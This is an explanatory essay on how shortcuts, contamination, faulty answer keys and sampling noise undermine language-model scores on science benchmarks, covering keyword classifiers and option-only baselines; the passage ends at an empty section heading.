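# Shortcut solutions and the validity of language model scores on science benchmarks

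## What a benchmark score measures and what a shortcut is

A science benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, which researchers use to measure what a model knows and how well it reasons. A grader, usually a program, compares the model's answers with the reference answers, and the score is the share that agree. People then treat the score as a measure of ability. They infer, for example, that a model with 80% on a chemistry benchmark knows more chemistry than one with 60%, but this inference holds only if the models used chemistry to get their answers.

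Consider this question, made up for illustration:

> Which of these compounds gives a basic solution when it dissolves in water?
>
> A. Sodium chloride
> B. Potassium nitrate
> C. Sodium acetate, because the acetate ion takes protons from water and leaves hydroxide ions behind
> D. Hydrogen chloride

A student who knows some acid–base chemistry picks C. Sodium chloride and potassium nitrate barely change the pH of water, hydrogen chloride makes it acidic, and acetate, the ion of a weak acid, takes protons from water. A student who knows none of this can also pick C, because it is by far the longest option and the only one that gives a reason. Question writers often use more words for the option that has to be right. Both students get the mark, so the mark alone doesn't show which of them knew the chemistry.

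The question, its options and its reference answer make up one *item*. The three wrong options are *distractors*. *Accuracy* is the share of items answered correctly, and *chance level* is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options. A *shortcut*, such as picking the longest option, is a way of getting an item right without the knowledge or reasoning that the item's author meant to test.

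Psychologists met the same problem more than a century ago with Clever Hans, a horse owned by the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten. Hans appeared to read, count and do sums, and tapped out his answers with a hoof. In his 1907 book *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes showing the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he still managed to see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he did not, so the blinders themselves did not cause the errors. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 and deliberately withheld the cue until the fourteenth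 tap, Hans tapped 14. Any test can be checked in the same way, by removing the suspected cue, leaving the task unchanged and seeing whether the performance survives.

### Internal and construct validity

A test has *internal validity* when only the ability under test explains the results. Hans's arithmetic exam had none, since head movements explained all the results. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability people say it measures. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) treats internal validity as a prerequisite for construct validity. This seems right, because a score produced by the length of the answer options cannot be a good measure of chemistry.

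A benchmark can be internally valid without measuring the ability it is named for. If every item in a benchmark titled "chemical reasoning" asked for a boiling point, and the options contained no clues, a model could succeed only by knowing boiling points, and its score would still be weak evidence about reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives a subtler case. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it does not predict success with larger numbers. The items cover less than the name of the ability suggests, even though nobody cheated and no clue gave the answers away.

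### Contamination, wrong answer keys and sampling noise

Shortcuts are only one reason why a score can mislead. Three others are easy to confuse with them.

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. Outsiders can rarely inspect that data, so Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, searched the web for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted an item only if the question itself appeared nearly word for word, and ignored pages that merely stated the fact behind it. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, ten models averaged 85% on the items found online and 75% on the rest. On SAT mathematics questions, however, accuracy was lower on the items found online, at 74% against 79%. A gap like the one on MMLU only suggests that contamination raised scores, because questions that circulate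 on flashcard sites may also be easier.

It is more useful to treat contamination and shortcuts separately because they need different fixes, even though a memorised answer lets a model skip the chemistry, as the longest-option rule does. Contamination depends on a model's history, so the same item can be familiar to one model and new to another. Freshly written items remove the problem, at least until they leak. The clue in option C is part of the item itself, so it is available even to a model that has never seen the question, and new items by a writer with the same habits will contain it again.

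Wrong answer keys mostly lower scores. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many fields. They kept 668 items unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Models' accuracy rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole corrected benchmark, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been faulty, where GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. One chemistry item, about a protein trimer that binds lipids, originally relied on wrong molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy the relation in the question. With the right masses, the lipid comes out at 1,501 daltons, which fits cardiolipin. Models helped check the items and drafted some of the repairs, so part of the gain could come from answer keys shifting towards answers that models tend to give. But human experts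 made the final decisions, and such a shift seems unlikely to account for 30 points.

Key errors come in several forms. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics items in the same exam had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other items had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question on metal fatigue depended on a maximum number of load cycles, and the key was based on ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports faults in the grader, such as a program that accepts "4" but marks "4.00" wrong. Balepur and colleagues found an item that asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the distractors is "does not change", which means the same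 thing, so even a model that understands the nuclear chemistry perfectly has to guess between them.

An error in the answer key can also raise a score if a model gives the same wrong answer. Frequent matches of this kind are a little suspicious. The model may be reproducing a common misconception that the item's author also held, or its training data may have included the key.

The last of the three is *sampling noise*. A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 60% on 100 items has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. With 1,000 items, the interval narrows to roughly 57% to 63%. On a test of 20 four-option items, a random guesser scores 40% or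 better about one time in ten. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

A larger test reduces noise, which can push a score either way, but it does not reduce the contribution of a shortcut. If question writers keep making correct options long, a test ten times the size measures the model's accuracy more precisely, but that accuracy still includes questions the model got right by choosing long options.

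### Correcting for chance

Raw accuracy is awkward to compare between tests. A model that scores 60% has done little on yes-or-no questions and quite a lot on questions with five options. *Cohen's kappa* puts both on one scale:

κ = (observed accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The numerator is what the model gained over guessing, and the denominator is the most it could have gained. On four-option items, 40% accuracy gives (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. On two-option items, 60% accuracy gives (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. In both cases, the model achieved a fifth of the possible gain. Zero means the model did no better than chance, and a negative value means it did systematically worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues needed this scale because the 19 benchmarks they studied had between two and seven options. They followed a convention in which agreement becomes detectable at about 0.2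 and considerable above 0.6.

Both calculations assume a balanced test, one in which each answer is correct equally often. On an unbalanced test, the chance level depends on how common each answer is. For example, Balepur and colleagues checked automatic judges of exam questions against human labels. In one set, about 93% of the labels were "not flawed", so a judge that always answered "not flawed" would have an accuracy of 0.93. Its kappa would be 0.00, because it could reach that accuracy without reading a single question. Setting chance at 50% would wrongly give the same judge a kappa of 0.86.

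Kappa corrects for blind guessing but not for guessing informed by clues in the test. If the longest option is correct on 55% of the items in a four-option chemistry test, always choosing it gives a kappa of 0.40 without any knowledge of chemistry. For a test with such clues, the proper floor is the score of the best rule that ignores the subject. Chance level can be calculated from the number of options, but finding this floor requires a search for such rules.

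### Molecules as text

In chemistry, the notation for molecules can also provide shortcuts. Language models usually receive a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text in which letters stand for atoms and neighbouring letters represent bonded atoms. Ethanol is `CCO`, two carbons followed by an oxygen. The string omits the hydrogen atoms because each atom's usual number of bonds determines how many there are. Starting from the other end gives `OCC`, which is equally valid and denotes the same molecule. Larger molecules have a great many valid strings.

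A chemist's answer to a question about ethanol should not depend on which of the two strings is used to represent it. If a model's answer does, the spelling has influenced it. Spelling conventions also tend to differ between databases and software packages, so a string can indicate its source as well as the molecule it represents.

### Whether a shortcut exists and whether a model uses it

Evidence about shortcuts concerns either whether a test contains a shortcut or whether a given model relies on it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish shortcut opportunities in the data from the decision rule a network learns. They trained a small image network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the other two. The moons were also smaller, so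 at least three rules would have worked, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, which was consistent with all three rules. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned position. A convolutional network, a common design that treats all parts of an image alike, could not have used this shortcut, so whether the opportunity in the pictures mattered depended on the network.

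Checking whether a benchmark contains a shortcut doesn't require a language model. If a crude rule such as "pick the longest option" beats chance by a wide margin, the shortcut exists, and the test is flawed no matter who takes it. But a high-scoring model may not have used that rule. A model that can work out why acetate solutions are basic would get the item above right even without the clue. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the two questions separately. They show that simple word patterns predict the answers on several benchmarks, then look for signs that language models rely on those patterns. They find some, but say this evidence is not conclusive, because the items with predictable answers may simply be easier. Evidence that a model does not rely on one clue is also inconclusive, because it may rely on another that nobody has thought to check.

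Finding out whether a model uses a clue requires changing or removing the clue, as Pfungst did. Suppose a model scores 85% on a test where the longest option is usually correct. If it still scores about 85% after an editor makes the options equally long, the clue made little difference to this model. If it falls to 60%, much of the score depended on length, provided the editing did not make the items harder in some other way. A blunter test is to show the model only the options, without the question.

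A test for a shortcut has to remove the cue completely. Before he had the large blinders, Pfungst tried smaller ones that the horse could peer over, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials without a view, which made it look as if the horse could do arithmetic. The acetate item has the same problem. Shortening option C to "Sodium acetate" removes the length clue but leaves acetate as the only organic ion in the list, so a guesser who looks for the odd one out will still choose C.

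## Predicting the answer from keywords

A *keyword classifier* can automatically find clues in a benchmark that nobody would think to look for, whereas somebody had to think of the rule of picking the longest option. The classifier is a simple statistical model that predicts an item's reference answer from the item's word counts alone, so it cannot follow an argument or calculate a pH. If it still predicts the answers to unseen items well, the wording usually contains clues to them.

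### Building the classifier

The method works best on a benchmark where every item has the same possible answers, such as true and false. It goes like this:

1. Divide the items at random into a training part, a validation part and a test part, for example 60%, 20% and 20%. Near-copies have to go into the same part, or the classifier can get a test item right because its twin was in the training part. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited 14 benchmarks with a relative of this method and always kept the two answers to a question together.
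2. List the words and the pairs of neighbouring words in the training items, and count how often each occurs in each item. "Chlorine gas is toxic" contains four words and three pairs: "chlorine gas", "gas is" and "is toxic". Each item becomes a long row of numbers, nearly all of them zero.
3. Fit a logistic regression (explained below) to the correct answers of the training items.
4. Repeat this with other settings, such as single words only, and keep the version that does best on the validation items.
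5. Score that version on the test items. Its scores on the other two parts are likely to be too high, because fitting and choosing have already used those items.

Logistic regression gives every word or word pair *i* a weight *wᵢ*. If word *i* occurs *xᵢ* times in an item, the model computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and turns the sum into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *b* is a constant that reflects how common true items are. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88% and a sum of −2 gives 12%. A positive weight pushes the prediction towards "true", and a negative weight pushes it towards "false". For benchmarks with three or more possible answers, each answer has its own set of weights.

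To fit the model, a program looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

½ Σ wᵢ² + C Σ ln(1 + e^(−yz))

The right-hand sum runs over the training items, with *y* = 1 for true items and *y* = −1 for false ones, and it grows when the classifier is confidently wrong. The left-hand sum penalises large weights, and *C* sets the balance between the two sums. Without the penalty, the classifier could memorise the training items, because a benchmark often has more distinct words than items, and a word that occurs in only one item identifies that item. A common variant penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which sets most weights to exactly zero and leaves a shorter list of words.

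Larger models can find subtler patterns, but anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression. A researcher can sort the words by weight and see which ones predict the answers. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure? (2026)*, an audit of a collection of fake news articles, uses logistic regression as the reference method for this reason.

### A small example

These six statements, invented for illustration, are the training items:

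| Statement | Answer | Count of "always" | Count of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metals always react with cold water. | False | 1 | 0 |
| An exothermic reaction always starts without heating. | False | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond is a good conductor of electricity. | False | 0 | 0 |
| Carbon monoxide is toxic. | True | 0 | 1 |
| Methanol is toxic to humans. | True | 0 | 1 |
| Water can act as an acid or as a base. | True | 0 | 0 |

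To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the classifier counts only "always" and "toxic". With *C* = 1, the best weights are −0.67 for "always" and +0.67 for "toxic", and *b* is 0. A statement with "toxic" gets a 66% probability of being true, a statement with "always" gets 34%, and a statement with neither gets 50%. Setting *C* to 10 weakens the penalty, so the weights grow to −2.13 and +2.13, and the probability for a statement with "toxic" rises from 66% to 89%. With no penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because in these six items every statement with "toxic" is true and every statement with "always" is false.

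On new statements, the classifier correctly labels "Chlorine gas is toxic" true and "A catalyst always changes the equilibrium constant" false, though nothing in it represents chlorine or catalysts. It incorrectly labels "Neon is toxic" true and "A neutral atom always has as many electrons as protons" false. Its accuracy on a real test would depend on how the question writers tend to word true and false statements. An easy way to write a false statement is to overstate a true one, for example by adding "always". If half of the statements with "always" were true, the word's weight would be close to zero.

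A classifier that counted every word would also give a positive weight to "as", which occurs in only one of the six statements, a true one. This link is accidental and would not help on new items. A dataset with thousands of different words and a few hundred items contains many such accidents, so only the score on unseen items is evidence of a clue.

### Early finds

Several early examples of such clues come from tests of *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The second sentence alone should not be enough to answer. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues hid the first sentence and trained a text classifier on the second. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain (2018)* reports that the classifier scored 67.0 on SNLI, a widely used dataset, and 53.9 on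 a more varied one called MultiNLI. Guessing would score about 33. Adam Poliak and colleagues extended the finding to ten datasets in the same year.

Gururangan's group also found that models trained on these datasets did better on the items that the classifier could answer without the first sentence. Pacchiardi and colleagues recount that other researchers then traced some of this success to individual words. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, could pick the right answer in a test of argument comprehension by relying on the word "not" and pairs such as "will not". BERT's accuracy was poor on new items they wrote in which these words pointed to the wrong answer. Pride Kavumba and colleagues found that BERT used the word "a" as a cue on COPA, a test of cause and effect.

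These older models had a good opportunity to learn such clues because researchers trained them on items from the same dataset. Researchers usually test today's language models without that training. These models could still have learned the clues from leaked items or from fine-tuning on similar questions, but it is less clear that they did.

### Nineteen benchmarks for language models

Pacchiardi and colleagues asked whether combinations of words predict the answers on newer benchmarks for large language models. Their 19 datasets cover causal and moral judgement, formal logic, metaphor, common sense, spatial and legal reasoning, and natural language inference, but not chemistry. Within each dataset, every item has the same answer options, so a single set of labels works throughout.

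For each dataset they tried 13 ways of turning an item into numbers. Twelve come from combining three choices. The classifier could use single words, or both single words and pairs. The text could be split into words, or into the word fragments that the language model GPT-2 uses. The numbers could be plain counts, records of whether each term occurs, or counts that give less weight to terms common across the dataset. The thirteenth way uses no keywords, only measures of how hard the text is to read and how varied its vocabulary is. They tried three penalties with each of the 13, picked the best penalty on the validation items and reported Cohen's kappa on the test items.

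On nine of the 19 datasets, the best classifier had a kappa above 0.2, the threshold for detectable agreement. Most of the nine showed fair to moderate agreement, which starts at 0.4 on the scale used. Kappa was consistently above 0.6 on Corporate Lobbying, a legal task with two possible answers, and SpaceNLI, a set of spatial inferences with three. If the answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.6 means 80% accuracy with two options and 73% with three. On other datasets kappa was close to zero or negative, so this kind of classifier could not predict the answers from the wording.

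Counts of single words worked best on the validation items for Corporate Lobbying, while including word pairs worked best for SpaceNLI. Giving less weight to common terms generally made predictions worse, which suggests that many of the useful clues were ordinary words found throughout a dataset. Plain counts gave almost the same results as recording only whether a word occurred, probably because a telltale word rarely occurs twice in one item. On nine datasets, measures of readability and vocabulary predicted the validation answers better than any of the word counts, so a clue can lie in the general style of the writing rather than in a particular word.

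Some of the datasets are small. PROA, a legal task with two options, has 95 items in this study, so even a test on all of them would give kappa a standard error of about 0.10. At that size, a kappa just over 0.2 would be weak evidence of a clue. The values above 0.6 are stronger evidence because they come from larger datasets, Corporate Lobbying with 3,267 items and SpaceNLI with 1,600.

Pacchiardi and colleagues compared language models' scores across datasets and found a similar spread whether the keyword classifier had done well or badly. So the classifier's success doesn't mean that a dataset is easy overall. It does limit what a model's score on that dataset can show. A language model with a kappa of 0.65 on Corporate Lobbying may understand the legal question very well, but the score alone doesn't establish this, because a program that counts words scores nearly as high.

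### Whether language models use the same words

The same study compared 44 language models from 11 developers. For each dataset, Pacchiardi and colleagues split the test items by whether the best keyword classifier had answered them correctly. A model that relies on the same words should do better on the items the classifier got right, while a model that solves the items as intended should do about equally well on both groups, if the groups are equally difficult.

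Many models did better on the items the classifier got right, most often on datasets where the classifier was accurate. But some models showed no gap on highly predictable datasets, and some showed a large gap on datasets where the classifier was poor. Word clues can hardly explain those large gaps, so part of the pattern is probably noise.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then kept only the datasets with a kappa of at least 0.2 and tested each family for a gap. Because testing 11 families makes it more likely that at least one gap will look significant by chance, they adjusted the p-values upwards. The adjusted values were 0.059 for Meta and OpenAI, 0.089 for Mistral AI and Writer, 0.158 for Anthropic, 0.199 for Aleph Alpha and above 0.5 for the other five families, including Google. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers call the evidence for the first four families moderate.

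Comparing a language model's accuracy on the items a keyword classifier gets right with its accuracy on the rest cannot show whether the model relies on keywords, because the items the classifier gets right may be easier. Suppose a chemistry test contains the statement "Cyanide is toxic". The classifier gets it right because statements containing "toxic" are usually true on the test. The language model gets it right because this is one of the best-known facts about cyanide. With enough items like this, the model would do better on the items the classifier gets right without using the same clue.

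Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because they expect easier items to help every capable model, and only some of the families show a gap. This argument is not very strong. Most of the families without a detectable gap had two models, tested on five datasets, while OpenAI had 18 models and at least a dozen datasets. A real difference in difficulty could easily go unnoticed in such small samples. Models that score close to chance would also show little or no gap, however easy some of the items were.

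The models are also old. The most recent include a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about the systems that people test today. A firmer answer would need items with the telltale words changed, like Niven and Kao's.

### Keyword baselines on science questions

There seems to be no published keyword baseline for a chemistry question set, although an ordinary laptop could run one. Part of the reason may be the format of chemistry benchmarks. According to *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models (2025)*, 2,441 of the 2,634 questions in ChemBench, a large chemistry benchmark, are multiple choice. Option C may be sodium acetate in one question and a boiling point in the next, so there is no stable label to predict from the words. A researcher would have to classify each option separately as correct or incorrect, which is a test for clues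 in the options. Size is another obstacle, since the exam collection MMLU has only 203 chemistry questions at high-school level and 100 at college level, which is very little to train a classifier on.

True/false sets don't have a changing label, and some have enough items. One existing set that would suit the method well has 930 statements about chemical elements, drawn from the periodic table of the PubChem database. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something? (2025)* reports that half of them are true.

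Another candidate is MSQA, a benchmark with 1,757 true/false questions in materials science, a field close to chemistry. Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to turn longer questions and answers into true/false form. Its first attempts often included details that revealed the answer, and too many of the answers were "true". They then asked GPT-4o to leave out unnecessary detail and told it in advance which answer each question should have, which produced 878 true and 879 false questions.

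This fixed the balance of the answers, but it may not have removed the word clues. GPT-4o wrote each question to be either true or false, and it may have worded the two kinds differently. Cheung and colleagues report no keyword baseline to test for this. Without step-by-step reasoning, Grok-3 scored 65%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 73% on these questions, where guessing gives 50%. If a keyword classifier scored 60%, it would match well over a third of even the best model's gain over guessing. If it scored 50%, the models' scores would be a little more convincing. Testing the classifier on a fifth of the questions, about 350, would measure its accuracy with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

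The nearest published results come from medicine. *MedNLI Is Not Immune (2021)* describes a simple word-based classifier that scored 62.6 on MedNLI, a natural language inference test with clinical sentences, without seeing the first sentence of each pair. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3. The item writers had produced one implied, one contradictory and one open sentence for each first sentence, as the writers of the general-language sets had, and their habits made many answers predictable from the second sentence alone, despite the medical content.

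A newer example is MedHallu, which pairs the correct conclusion of a medical study with a false one written by a language model. Namjoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations and hedging words. Its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen false one, was 0.821, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Length alone gave 0.710, so the correct and false answers also differ in other ways. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the same kind of classifier had high accuracy, but no higher than always giving the more common label would achieve.

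Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained a classifier on counts of single words and sequences of two or three words from SciQ, a set of science questions that they turned into true and false statements. They wanted to know whether writing style could explain the political leanings of language models trained on the same data, so they applied the classifier to political statements. Their samples from SciQ include a false statement that word pairs might catch. It calls something "a valid", because a wrong option has replaced the noun "hypothesis", so it can be rejected on grammar alone.

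A keyword classifier's high score would need more careful interpretation in chemistry than in most subjects, because some words carry real chemical information. *Learning simple heuristic rules for classifying materials based on chemical composition* (Ma and Soljačić, 2025) uses logistic regression to predict whether a material is a metal. The model assigns each element a number and averages these numbers according to each element's share of the material. For LiCa₂Mg, calcium counts for half and lithium and magnesium for a quarter each. A positive average means "metal". The mathematics is almost the same as in a keyword classifier, with elements in place of words, but the learned rule is a piece of chemistry. If a benchmark asked which materials are metals, a classifier could do well by giving weight to "Ca" and "Mg" without there being any flaw in the questions' wording. A large weight on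 "always" would indicate such a flaw, so distinguishing the two cases requires inspecting the weights.

### What keyword classifiers miss

A keyword classifier adds up word weights and mostly ignores word order. If "always" signalled a false statement in questions about metals and a true one in questions about atoms, its overall weight could be near zero, and the classifier would miss the clue unless a word pair happened to capture it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes (2026)* gives an example from classifying text as positive or negative. A classifier based on words and word pairs had an AUC of 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that read a language model's internal states. The difference comes from phrases such as "not bad", sarcasm, and negations that affect a whole clause. Word pairs can capture "not bad" if it is common enough in the training items, but not a longer phrase such as "not at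 all bad".

The method also needs enough labelled items to learn from. In the same paper, a word-based classifier for abusive language had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. The smaller sample made the same clues in the text look weaker. Many science benchmarks have only a few hundred items, so a classifier trained on them may underestimate how much the wording reveals.

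Some clues can be found without training a model. *Multi-Legal-Bench (2026)* describes a program that searches the first 1,500 characters of a court document for the name of one of the possible answers. If it finds several, it picks the longest, and if it finds none, it gives the most common answer. On one Dutch task, the program reached 96% accuracy and a kappa of 0.93. On another, it had a kappa of 0, while language models reached 0.78 to 0.96. That result rules out only the clue the program searched for, so the models may have understood the documents or used some other clue.

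Namjoo and colleagues likewise warn that a low score in their own audit limits how much the features they measured can reveal, but does not show that a test is free of shortcuts. If a whole benchmark consisted of questions like the sodium acetate one, with the correct option placed at random among A, B, C and D, a classifier that predicted the letter from the word counts of each item would do no better than chance, even though someone could pass by always picking the longest option.

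## Clues in the answer options

Some clues, such as which option is longest, require comparing the options within an item. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) distinguishes these from clues in the wording of a single option, such as the word "not". One of its examples is a mathematics item with the options 1, 2, "2, 3" and 6. The answer is "2, 3", which doesn't look correct by itself but is the only option with two numbers. Clues within single options did not fully explain how often language models picked the right answer from the options alone, so the models probably compared options too.

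### How options stand out

Correct options are often the longest because they may need a condition, a reason or a complete list to be defensible. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports a check of its own items in which the correct option was the single longest in over 55% of them, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Correct options averaged 86.6 characters and distractors 69.8. All 49 uses of "always" were in distractors, and all 13 uses of "may" were in correct options.

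The developers then added technical detail to 136 distractors and the word "may" to 13, so that "has no effect" became "may have no effect". The correct option was still the longest in 43.2% of items. On four-option items, that is a kappa of 0.24, so the clue is weaker but still present. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* points out that picking the longest option would now fail more often than it succeeds, but the same is true of random guessing. Adding "may" also makes a distractor harder to call false.

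An option can also stand out by being a different kind of thing from the rest. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, reproduce a question from the science dataset SciQ about which type of tree dominates temperate forests. The options are "fungus", "vines", "deciduous" and "shrubs". Only "deciduous" is an adjective that can describe a tree, so the question can be answered from grammar alone.

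*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) gives a chemistry example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per item. The question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine options are numbers followed by "J/K", and the correct one is "0" with no unit. The total is zero because the gas gains 0.5 × 8.314 × ln 2 = 2.88 J/K and the surroundings lose the same amount.

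The language model Gemma 3 27B got this item wrong. It calculated the change for the gas, left out the surroundings and chose 3.2 J/K as the nearest option. It would have answered correctly if it had used the missing unit as a clue instead of attempting the chemistry.

Words that an option shares with the question can also be a clue. A writer with one fact in mind may use the same terms in the question and the correct option, then use other terms in the distractors.

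### Rules that need no training

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, turned several of these clues into rules that a short program can apply to any multiple-choice test. The procedure for one item is:

1. List the distinct words in the question and in each option. (The original program also lists short word sequences.)
2. Give every option a score under one of five rules:
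   - *Overlap*: the number of listed words it shares with the question.
   - *Longest*: its number of characters.
   - *Shortest*: its number of characters with a minus sign.
   - *Odd one out*: its average similarity to the other options, with a minus sign.
   - *Cluster*: the same average without the minus sign.
3. Pick the option with the highest score. If several options tie, keep them all.
4. If the correct option is among *m* options kept, award 1/*m* of a mark. Otherwise, award nothing.

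The rule's accuracy is its average mark over all items. The fraction in step 4 is the average mark for choosing at random among the tied options. A program that always chose the first tied option would score higher on a test that happens to put correct options early, for reasons unrelated to the rule.

The similarity in step 2 is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words two options share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

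J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here is an invented item to try the rules on:

> Which change makes sugar dissolve faster in water?
>
> A. Using large crystals
> B. Using colder water
> C. Stirring the mixture
> D. Using less water

The answer is C. Options A and B share "using" and have five distinct words between them, so their similarity is 1/5 = 0.20. A and D also have a similarity of 0.20, for the same reason. B and D share "using" and "water" out of four distinct words, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.50. C shares no words with any other option. B's average similarity to the other three options is (0.20 + 0.50 + 0) / 3 = 0.23.

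| Option | Words shared with the question | Characters, with spaces | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 0.13 |
| B | 1 | 18 | 0.23 |
| C (correct) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 16 | 0.23 |

The odd-one-out rule picks C and earns a full mark. The longest-option rule ties between A and C and earns half a mark. The overlap and cluster rules both tie between B and D, the shortest-option rule picks D, and all three earn nothing. The clue is that the writer began every distractor with "Using". A single item proves little, but if a writer does this throughout a test, the odd-one-out rule will have a high average score.

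Piercy and colleagues tested the five rules on six benchmarks of questions about videos. On each benchmark, the best rule beat chance by between 2.9 and 9.7 percentage points. They chose the best rule after seeing the scores, which inflates its result, and they describe that result as an upper limit for these five rules. On the smallest benchmark, which has 454 items, the score of a rule no better than chance would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the best of five such rules would typically beat chance by two or three points. The 4.1 points they found there are therefore weak evidence of a clue. The 9.7 points on EgoSchema, which has 500 items, are much stronger evidence. Choosing the rule on separate validation items would avoid this bias.

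The language model Gemini 3.6 Flash, given the questions and options without the videos, beat the best of the five rules on all six benchmarks, by 10.8 points on average. Part of that lead may come from general knowledge of what tends to happen in videos, and part from clues that the rules are too crude to express.

### Training a classifier on the options alone

A researcher can train a model to find the clues instead of naming them in advance. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's own training items where these existed, and otherwise on a random half of the test items. They then scored it only on test items it had not trained on.

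| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from many fields. MMMU-Pro has questions about images, which the classifier was not given either. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of it.

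TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shows how hard it is to remove clues by redesigning the items. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that picking the odd one out among the options gave high accuracy without reading the question. The benchmark's developers then released a second version with one correct and one incorrect option per item, so neither could be the odd one out. The trained classifier still reached 83%, so the correct and incorrect options must differ in some other way.

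The MMMU-Pro figure may be too high. The benchmark includes each question twice, once as text with an image and once as a screenshot, and Chandak and colleagues pooled the two sets. Unless they kept both versions of a question together when they split the data into training and test sets, the classifier could have recognised options from its training data.

### Trained and prompted scores

The classifier scored 41% on MMLU-Pro after training on thousands of the benchmark's options with the correct ones marked. Models are not normally given this training before an evaluation, so the 41% overstates what a model ignorant of the subject would score if it simply took the test. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same Qwen3-4B with the options and did no fine-tuning, it scored 23%, which is a kappa of 0.14 instead of 0.34.

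The trained score measures how much a model can get from the options after learning the benchmark's patterns, while the prompted score is closer to what one particular model can get from them without that training. Even 23% need not come from shallow clues, since a model may infer the missing question and then answer it from knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that models rely on option length even without special training. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that read both images and text. In one experiment with 200 bird pictures, the correct option was short and a wrong one was long. The researchers decoded the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, layer by layer. The early layers showed almost no preference for the long option, but one appeared in the middle layers, before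 the model had settled on an answer. They conclude that length often outweighs what is in the picture when the options differ only subtly. Results from a small model on bird pictures are weak evidence about how a large model answers chemistry questions, but the effect persisted across the models and datasets they tried.

### Why GoldenSwag reached 93%

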